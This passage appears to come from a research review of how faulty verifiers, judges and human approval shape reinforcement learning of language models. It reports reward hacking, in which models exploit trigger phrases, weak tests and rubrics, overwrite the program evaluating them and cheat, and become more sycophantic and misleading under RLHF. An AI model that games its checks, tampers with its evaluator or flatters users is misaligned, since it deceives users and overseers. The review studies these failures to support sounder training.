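| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% under the same sampling settings. The random errors lowered Qwen's score by only a few points, whereas the "python" trigger made it lose an ability it already had. Qwen learned to write something resembling a Python program and then invent a result, since it could not run the code. With the "Certainly" trigger, it opened its answer with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly.

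How often a trigger appears affects whether training favours it over correct answers. Suppose a model produces eight outputs for 17 × 24. Two correctly give 408, and one of the six wrong ones contains a trigger, a word that makes the verifier accept any output containing it. The three accepted outputs each earn a reward of 1 and have an advantage of +1.29. The correct outputs contribute +2.58 in total and the trigger contributes +1.29, so correct answers increase faster. If four wrong outputs contain the trigger instead, each accepted output has an advantage of +0.58, and the trigger contributes +2.31 while the correct answers contribute only +1.15. Whichever behaviour starts out more common tends to increase faster. Once the verifier accepts every output, all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

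The damage also depends on what accompanies the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those outputs are correct more often than others for the same question. The researchers tested dozens of three-word trigger phrases in separate runs with OLMo and describe four of them in detail.

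| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases "to the result" and "add the first" occur in sound solutions, so training made them more common along with correct answers. But once nearly every output contained such a phrase, the verifier could no longer distinguish good solutions from bad ones, and accuracy stopped improving. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was associated with wrong answers about as strongly as "Reason step by", but was only half as common. Correct solutions spread faster, and the phrase disappeared.

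The initial value of J could not have predicted these results. The models began with an accuracy of roughly 20%, and no phrase in the table appeared in more than 12.8% of outputs. At most about 16% of wrong answers could therefore have contained the trigger phrase in any run, so J started at 0.84 or higher in all four. Yet a verifier with random errors and a J of only 0.5 did far less harm than the one triggered by "reason step by". J fell during training as the policy learned the trigger, and reached zero once every wrong output contained it.

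Several further experiments by Egashira and colleagues fit this explanation:

- Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier did it no harm.
- When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A correct answer then earned twice as much on average as a wrong one with the trigger.
- Accepting approximate answers only above the correct value, or only below it, did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier began with fewer false positives. It seems to have taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.
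- A verifier that rejected every answer in English caused only a delay, even though it rejected almost all correct answers at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that misled the language detector.

In that last experiment, the policy could avoid the false negatives and still give correct answers. But if a checker rejects every answer in one subject, changing style won't help, and the model will learn nothing in that subject.

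### Exploitation of real verifiers

Planted words are artificial, but policies also learn to use stock phrases that fool language-model judges. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

A program that checks only part of the task can be just as exploitable. Helff and colleagues, also in the survey, used logic puzzles that ask a model for a general rule explaining how some examples are labelled. Their checker tested only whether the submitted rule gave the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list each example's label, which passes the check without stating any rule. One model did this on 74% of the hard tasks. Measured reward and true reward began to diverge around step 250.

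Formal verification has the same weakness when the specification is incomplete. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. The share of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but many specifications were so weak that a program could meet them without solving the task, and the models exploited this. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their attempts, training raised the verified share from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller but more credible improvement.

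Not every false positive leads to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three families of models on programming tasks with naturally weak test suites. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by about eight points but changed accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.2. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow. A likely reason is that each weak suite misses a different bug, so no single habit earns reward across many tasks the way repeating a word does. But almost half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that researchers could have identified in advance by inspecting the test suites.

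### Wrong answers in the key

A wrong answer key is also a systematic error, and its effect depends on whether the policy ever produces the answer in the key. If the key for 17 × 24 lists 7,311, which the policy never gives, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The misprint 398 does harm because the policy already gives that answer. The verifier then rejects every correct answer and accepts two of the six wrong ones, so J = 1 − 2/6 − 1 = −0.33 for this question.

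Zhu and Kang tested errors of this kind by replacing correct labels with wrong answers the model had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were noisy, and 9.8 points when all of them were. (About 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were actually correct.) The trained model was also less likely than the untrained model to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts, because selection had narrowed its range of answers and removed some correct ones.

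The losses are still smaller than a negative J would suggest. Egashira and colleagues report that random labels made training collapse in the same study, whereas plausible wrong answers only reduced the benefit. Considering each question separately, one would expect plausible wrong answers to do more harm. One explanation is that a solution ending in a common mistake usually contains much correct work, and rewarding it improves the model on other questions. This agrees with what Lv and colleagues found when they rewarded only phrases. This explanation also implies that a trainer can't predict the overall result just by averaging J over questions.

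### Remedies

*Gradient correction* uses known error rates to recover the true reward on average. The simplest version replaces each reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/J. For the model verifier with J = 0.502, an accepted output gets 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. Correct outputs average 1 and wrong ones average 0, but the random variation is about twice as large. If J is close to zero, the correction becomes too noisy to use.

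Correcting rewards for the verifier's error rates has no effect in GRPO if the trainer does it before normalisation, because subtracting a constant from all the rewards and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. The methods in Gupta and Joshi's survey apply the correction after normalisation, which mainly changes the size of the updates. Egashira and colleagues describe one of these methods as effectively a change in learning rate. Cai and colleagues' version needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier model. It raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even with the true error rates. Nobody in the survey had tested gradient correction against exploitable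 false positives. It is unlikely to help there, because a single average error rate doesn't separate outputs that contain the trigger for a false positive from those that don't.

A *better verifier* addresses the cause but does not always improve training by much. One system consults a small model whenever a rule-based checker rejects an answer, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. Another verifier was far more accurate than the usual checker on a fixed set of answers but improved training by only 0.8 points. Judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, but those that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before training.

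Removing a specific loophole is more effective when the trainer knows what it is. In the logic puzzles, Helff and colleagues kept measured reward close to true reward by using a checker that tests whether a rule still works on an equivalent version of the puzzle. A list of labels fails this test, much as a memorised answer of 408 fails when the problem changes from 17 × 24 to 17 × 25. Zhang found that repairing the 18 weakest test suites would remove about half of the undeserved reward. Retraining a judge on the strings that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused in an earlier experiment. However, a new search still found strings that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

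*Periodic oracle checks* replace the faulty verifier with a trusted one, or oracle, on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that one trusted step in ten was enough for runs that would otherwise have plateaued to keep improving, though with a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required one in two. The policy usually still produced the trigger, but it also produced correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every output, so the advantages on its steps were zero and the model learned only from the trusted steps. This method works well when trusted checks are expensive, but it can't be used when nobody can perform them.

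### A decision rule for trainers

Before training, a trainer can also search the sample used to estimate J for properties that the verifier's mistakes share. For each property, the trainer then needs to know how often it appears and whether outputs with it are correct more or less often than other outputs for the same questions.

| What the sample shows | Likely result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| J is zero or negative | No learning, or decline | Replace the verifier or the answer key |
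| J is positive and the errors share no property | Slower learning, perhaps lower final accuracy | Train longer, with a weak drift penalty or none |
| Rejected correct answers share a format | Delay, and a change of style | Make the checker accept the format |
| Accepted wrong answers share a property that usually goes with correct work | Plateau | Close the loophole, or use a trusted verifier on some steps |
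| Accepted wrong answers share a common property that goes with wrong work | Collapse | Do not train until the loophole is closed |
| Accepted wrong answers share a rare property that goes with wrong work | Usually little effect | Train, and track how often the property appears |

The trainer should calculate J separately for each kind of question, since a good average can hide a negative J on some of them. A small number of trusted checks throughout training is more informative than the reward. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy on those checks does not improve, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the verifier.

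No study has established the threshold between "rare" and "common". In Egashira and colleagues' examples, a trigger in 5.9% of outputs was harmless and one in 12.8% ruined training, but both figures come from one arithmetic task with planted errors. The research as a whole is also narrow. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics and rarely with more than 32 billion parameters. They found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks.

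The last row of the table is the least reliable, because a policy may discover a harmful behaviour later. In one experiment in the survey, models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. Their early attempts failed and they went back to solving the problems, but later attempts succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, eventually cheated in 99.9% of its outputs and solved 1.2% of the problems. A sample taken before training would have shown little sign of the cheating.

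## When approval does the selecting

When a person or a judging model supplies the reward, training favours whatever that judge accepts. The judge's approval matches the truth only as far as the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a hurried person marks the eight answers to 17 × 24 by checking only the last digit, which must be 8 because 7 × 4 = 28. The person accepts the four answers that are either 408 or 398 and rejects the other four, assuming none of those ends in 8. Each accepted answer has an advantage of +1, and each rejected one has an advantage of −1.

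Training on these verdicts makes 408 and 398 more common at the same rate, until the policy gives only these two answers. Accuracy doubles, from 25% to 50%. But the person at first accepted only two of the six wrong answers and now accepts every wrong answer, so J falls from 0.67 to zero. This happens even though the person is no worse a judge than before, because training has left only wrong answers that they can't detect.

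### Human approval as the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model more correct or only more convincing, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a large suite.

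For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts than actual correctness did (0.59 compared with 0.49).

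Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading-comprehension answer and ten for each program. They could consult the passage, but reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
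| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which wrong programs could pass. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

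The reading results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage. The policy was given so little of it during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore make arguments more persuasive but could hardly improve the answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model and a newer policy, and gave both the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer policy but the original truncation, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from providing the full passage.

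The critics did not repeat the human study. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of their critique, they also say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply in the same paper that truncation is common in practice, and that hiding the passage simulates a person who has no time to check it.

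Both results agree with the theory, and the dispute is about how realistic a judge that can't see the passage is. A reward model without the passage has a J close to zero for the answers, so accuracy should not improve. The reward model with the passage evidently had a positive J. The original study is good evidence of what happens when a judge can't check an answer, but it only weakly supports the claim that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect.

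### Sycophancy in a released model

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering users to win their approval, whether or not they are right. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

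OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. Approval was part of both the training reward and the release test, so the test was prone to miss the same flaws as the reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a measurement of how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

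### Claims that ignore the model's own estimate

A policy trained on approval can also stop using information it has. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compared a simulated shopping assistant, built on the open model Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the user could see only the prices. The researchers tested truth-tracking directly by changing the table's entry for one feature of the cheapest product and keeping everything else the same.

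| Table entry for the feature | Claims that the product has it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Changing the entry from present to absent lowered the share of positive claims by 76 percentage points before training, but by only 30 after. The association between the table entries and the claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

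To estimate what the model "believed", Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to the answer's first token. Their *Bullshit Index* measures how little the model's claims depend on this estimate:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average estimates for statements the model claims are true and false, σ is the standard deviation of all the estimates, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose the estimates for four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model affirms the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it affirms the first and third instead, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. If it lies consistently and affirms only the last two, its claims still depend on its estimates, so the index is again 0.01 and only the sign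 of r differs from the honest case.

RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. A model can therefore still distinguish true from false after training, even if this ability has little effect on its output. Strictly speaking, an inner evaluator must also affect what the model does, and the model's estimate of what is true had lost much of its effect. The reward did not encourage the model to use that estimate, because telling a user that the cheapest product lacks a feature is honest but disappointing.

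In this experiment, the prompt contained the relevant fact whenever it was known, so the result may not apply to facts a model must recall or work out. The estimate is also another answer from the model, not a direct measurement of its internal state. When Wen and colleagues tried to identify misleading programs from a model's activations, their probe did little better than chance.

The training also made *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, more common and more harmful. For example, a seller may mention a fund's strong past returns and omit its high risk. A verifier that checks each statement separately would accept the seller's claim about returns.

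### Rubrics and judging models

For open-ended questions, developers often give a judging model a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is roughly their share of the total weight. This can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

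The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with GRPO. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76% to 83% of criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. The researchers compared the model's responses every 25 steps to measure *judge error*, the weighted share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

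With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Both judges made similar mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or credited a related idea in place of the required one. For example, a criterion that asks for a drug and its dose might be marked as met when the response names only the drug.

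*Rubric error* remained even with the stronger judge. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's responses for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's responses for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the rubric-free ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
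| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a topic, a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking accuracy or penalising unwanted content. Suppose a rubric for 17 × 24 gives three points each for naming a method, showing partial products and stating a conclusion, but only one point for the correct product. Because the fault is in the rubric, even a judge that applies it perfectly will give 0.9 to a solution that does the first three but ends in the wrong answer, 398, and 0.1 to the correct answer, 408, given alone.

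Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence about the cause is correlational, because they did not change the weights and retrain. They also ran each configuration only once and used a panel of models, not verified facts, as their reference.

The policy's own probabilities were a better sign of judge error than the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled responses with the rubric in the prompt, then compared how likely the policy was to write them with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the *self-internalization gap*, correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking near the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. The gap was not a sign of rubric error, since with the stronger judge it kept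 shrinking even as the panel's rubric-free ratings fell below those of the original model.

### Whether a cheap judge is enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using a range of judges. Three frontier models then scored the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, as the judge scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge. Gemma captured 95% of the available improvement and cost about 99% less than grading with the frontier models. An even cheaper judge captured 82% on average, but only 46% on one medical evaluation.

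A judge's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict how well it worked in training. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of met criteria that a judge recognises) of about 0.76. The policy trained with Gemma as judge was among the best, but Qwen, judging its own training, left the policy worse than before. Plesner and colleagues do not explain the failure, but exploitable errors in Qwen's judgments could have caused it.

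The two studies disagree less about judge error than their titles suggest. Both found that weak judges can do harm, but a cheap judge in 2026 isn't necessarily weak. Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge dates from 2024, while their stronger one is an open model that Plesner and colleagues also had among their candidates.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how the papers measure success. Plesner and colleagues asked frontier models to score the policies with rubrics. This detects mistakes by the training judge, but a policy that exploits a faulty rubric still gets a high score. By this measure, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy with the stronger judge would also look successful, although the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model. The evidence therefore supports using a cheap judge to raise rubric scores, but it does not establish that the answers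 become more accurate. A trainer who saves money on the judge could spend some of it on checking facts without the rubric.

Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so others can't assume that it will work in a different setting. They never trained a policy with the expensive frontier judges, so the comparison does not show how well such a policy would have performed.

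### Meta-evaluation rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) replaced the rubric with questions that apply to every prompt, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a judging model assigns to "Yes". They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics with the model as its own judge and no answer key. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly the same as when it was trained with the correct answers.

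With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write stock assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and to repeat the answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model learned patterns that most of the judges accepted.

Giving the judge the true answer in 10% of evaluations kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the damage. So few may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the judge's "Yes" probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, while 0.001 gives −6.9. If a stock phrase gets a high "Yes" probability on every ordinary question, the rewards on those questions are almost equal and have little effect. When the judge has the true answer, a wrong response can receive a very large penalty.

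The early success is weaker evidence than it appears, because part of the rise to 90% may have been possible with little information about which answers were correct, as when Lv and colleagues rewarded only phrases.

### Adversarial critics

An *adversarial critic* is a language model that looks for a mistake in the policy's output, unlike the critic in PPO, which predicts reward. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one alongside a policy that writes short biographies. The critic picks a claim that it predicts is false, and an external validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the claim is false, the policy receives 1 if it is true, and the other model receives 0.

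Checking one claim can be enough because a biography is fully correct only if its worst claim is correct. If R(c) is 1 when claim c is true and 0 otherwise, then

R(c₁) × R(c₂) × … × R(cₙ) = min R(cᵢ)

In a biography with 27 claims, three of them false, checking one claim at random finds an error 11% of the time, while a perfect critic would find one every time. A persuasive critic gains nothing from a false accusation, because the validator makes the decision.

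Wu and colleagues compared this method with checking every claim and with a reward model that checks none. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training method | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
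| Adversarial critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The adversarial critic gave the most accurate biographies with 5.7 times fewer checks than the exhaustive method. The policy also made more true claims than before training, so it did not succeed merely by writing less. In four-sentence biographies, the reward model lowered the share of true claims from 69.6% to 65.4%. The adversarial method also did best on average in programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program may fail, and it used only 9% of the training data its competitors used.

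This remedy still depends on an evaluator outside the policy. The critic reduces the resources needed to use that evaluator, but it cannot correct the evaluator's mistakes. Wu and colleagues used FactScore both to validate claims during training and to measure the share of true claims afterward. A false statement that FactScore accepts would count as a success both times, as would a biography that misleads by omission.

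## Choosing among many attempts at run time

A developer can also use a verifier at run time, without training anything, to choose among many answers to the same question. Whether the chosen answer is more accurate than a single attempt depends on coverage (whether any of the answers is correct) and selection (whether the verifier picks a correct one).

### Coverage and selection

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of the samples is right. *Selection* is the step in which the program picks one, ideally a right one. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, then k independent samples have a coverage of

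pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For 17 × 24, where p is 0.25, coverage is 25% with one sample, 90% with eight and 99% with sixteen. But if the program picks one of the eight at random, the returned answer is still right 25% of the time. The same holds for any rule whose choice is unrelated to correctness, such as always returning the last sample. Without a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, search therefore raises coverage but not the accuracy of the returned answer.

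Researchers calculate pass@k with an answer key or a test suite, so it shows how accurate the system would be if that same verifier also chose among the k attempts. A high pass@k is evidence of ability only when k is realistic. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomically large k, even a program emitting random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

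### Resampling until a verifier accepts

The simplest search draws answers until the verifier accepts one. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The verifier's J is then 0.90, about the same as the rule-based checker's on MATH-500. In 10,000 attempts, it would accept 95 of the 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so 16% of the accepted answers would be right.

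The program needs 17 attempts on average to get an acceptance. Allowing it a million attempts makes it almost certain to return something, but that answer is still right only 16% of the time. The odds show why:

odds that an accepted answer is right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − ρ⁻)/ρ⁺

Here the second factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, or about 16%. A policy that is right 20% of the time starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 19 to 4, or 83%. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. To reach 90% from a policy that is right 1% of the time, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%. A second verifier with independent errors and the same error rates would multiply the odds by 19 again, raising the 16% to 78%, but running the same deterministic checker twice would not change the odds.

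*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, makes this argument and tests it on HumanEval and MBPP. The study used the original unit tests as the verifier and the extended test suites to judge correctness. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often than those by stronger ones. For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's level. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

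The accepted answers also get worse with more attempts when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with 58% easy tasks, where 87% of its attempts are right, and 42% hard ones, where 13% are. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following:

| Attempt | Chance that a task still unresolved is hard | Accepted programs that are right |
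|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |
| Much later | Nearly 100% | 37% |

The policy does not change between attempts. Easy tasks get an accepted program early, so a task that has already had two rejections is almost certainly hard. Across all tasks, a single attempt is right 56% of the time, and unlimited resampling raises this to 72%.

Whether that improvement is worth having depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt in this example already does more harm than good. If it does ten times as much harm, the developer should not use the model for these tasks at all. In the experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared. It was much higher in some other settings, because the false positives of the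 Code Llama and Command models increased only gradually. The experiments also used a favourable case, with tests written by people and assumed to have no false negatives. False negatives mostly lead to extra attempts, unless the verifier rejects every correct solution to a problem.

### Best-of-N with an imperfect score

In *best-of-N*, the program draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple rule for how much this helps. Measure quality G and score P in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. (This ρ is unrelated to the error rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻.) Then

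expected quality of the chosen output = ρ × E[max(P₁, …, P_N)]

The proof splits quality into a part that the score predicts and a remainder: G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z, where Z is independent of every score. Choosing the highest P gives no information about Z, which therefore still averages zero. Only ρP contributes to the gain, which is as follows, in standard deviations of quality:

| Samples | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
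|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 |

The last column is the random pick from the arithmetic example. In the middle column, the program needs nearly 600 samples to match the result of 10 samples with a perfect score.

The rule assumes independent samples and a joint normal distribution of quality and score. Under that assumption, a very high score predicts quality just as reliably as an ordinary one. This often fails with a real judge, because the highest-scoring output among thousands may be the one the judge overrates most.

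Reddy M and Karmakar chose among very short programs, scoring them either by running them or with a judge that only counted tokens and pairs of tokens. They measured a program's quality as the share of eight input-output examples it matched. Choosing the best of 2,048 candidates by running them raised average quality from 0.08 to 0.83. Choosing with the token-counting judge raised quality up to about 512 candidates, but with more candidates quality fell back to 0.10 while the judge's scores kept rising.

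The correlation also predicted results poorly in the paper's other tests. In a larger set of programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what execution did. Real language-model judges had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 74% with 32 candidates, because they ranked the best outputs well even though their scores did not rise in proportion to quality. A version of the rule based on rank correlation predicted those results with a median error of 4%. The work is a preprint with deliberately small experiments, but it gives developers good reason to test a selector at the N they will use rather than rely on a correlation measured over ordinary outputs.

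### The generation-verification gap

When no outside verifier is available, a developer can ask the model to judge its own samples. This works only if the model judges answers better than it produces them, and higher accuracy at judging is not enough to show that. A model that answers correctly 25% of the time and labels every answer wrong is 75% accurate as a judge, but its labels can't help select an answer because they are the same for every sample.

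Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, avoid this problem by defining the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement that selection produces. It is the accuracy of the answers after filtering or reweighting by the judge's scores, minus the accuracy before. For one problem and a judge that accepts a share q of the answers, some algebra links this to the Youden index:

gap = J × p(1 − p)/q

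The language-model verifier with a J of 0.502 accepts 46% of the answers to 17 × 24, so its gap is 0.502 × 0.1875/0.46 = 0.20. Accuracy rises from 25% to 45%, the precision calculated earlier. The gap is positive only if J is positive, and it is zero if the policy always or never solves the problem.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) and had a model judge each answer once. They measured the gap between the accuracy of the answers selected by the judge and the accuracy of all the answers. On mathematics, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap with nearly any judging method, although they solved some of the problems. Larger models usually had a positive gap, especially when they wrote out a justification before giving a score. The gap grew when a stronger model judged the same generator's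 answers, and shrank when the same judge scored a stronger generator's answers, probably because the stronger generator's remaining mistakes are subtler. When the researchers repeatedly trained a model on answers it had selected itself, the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds.

Most of their models gained nothing on information retrieval from judging their own answers. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) help explain this in *The Future of Facts* by following facts through training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then tested whether a model could state the answer, accept it when someone else proposed it, and reject a wrong alternative.

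All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them, and at some points verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. More exposure to the facts usually closed this gap. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because generation collapsed while verification declined more slowly. Frontier models showed a similar pattern for real events, including share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither verify nor generate facts about the least documented events, could verify but not generate those about somewhat better documented events, and could do both for the best documented. The gap therefore seems to exist mainly for facts that appear a moderate number of times in a model's training data.

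Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers and continued training the models on paraphrases of the new versions. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer. But when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new and the old one, presumably because no training text had said that the old one was wrong. Such a model has a J near zero when judging between these two answers.

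A judge's score in such tests also depends on the wrong answers it is given. "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", and a model's own mistakes are usually more like "London". A judge that does well on wrong answers chosen by an experimenter may therefore do worse in best-of-N, where it has to reject the plausible errors that its own generator produces.

The gap also appears in tasks that have no single right answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models compare their own short stories in pairs and choose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single samples, and this preference was stronger with more samples and with the larger Qwen3 model. This shows that the models can select for another model's preferences, which may have little to do with truth.

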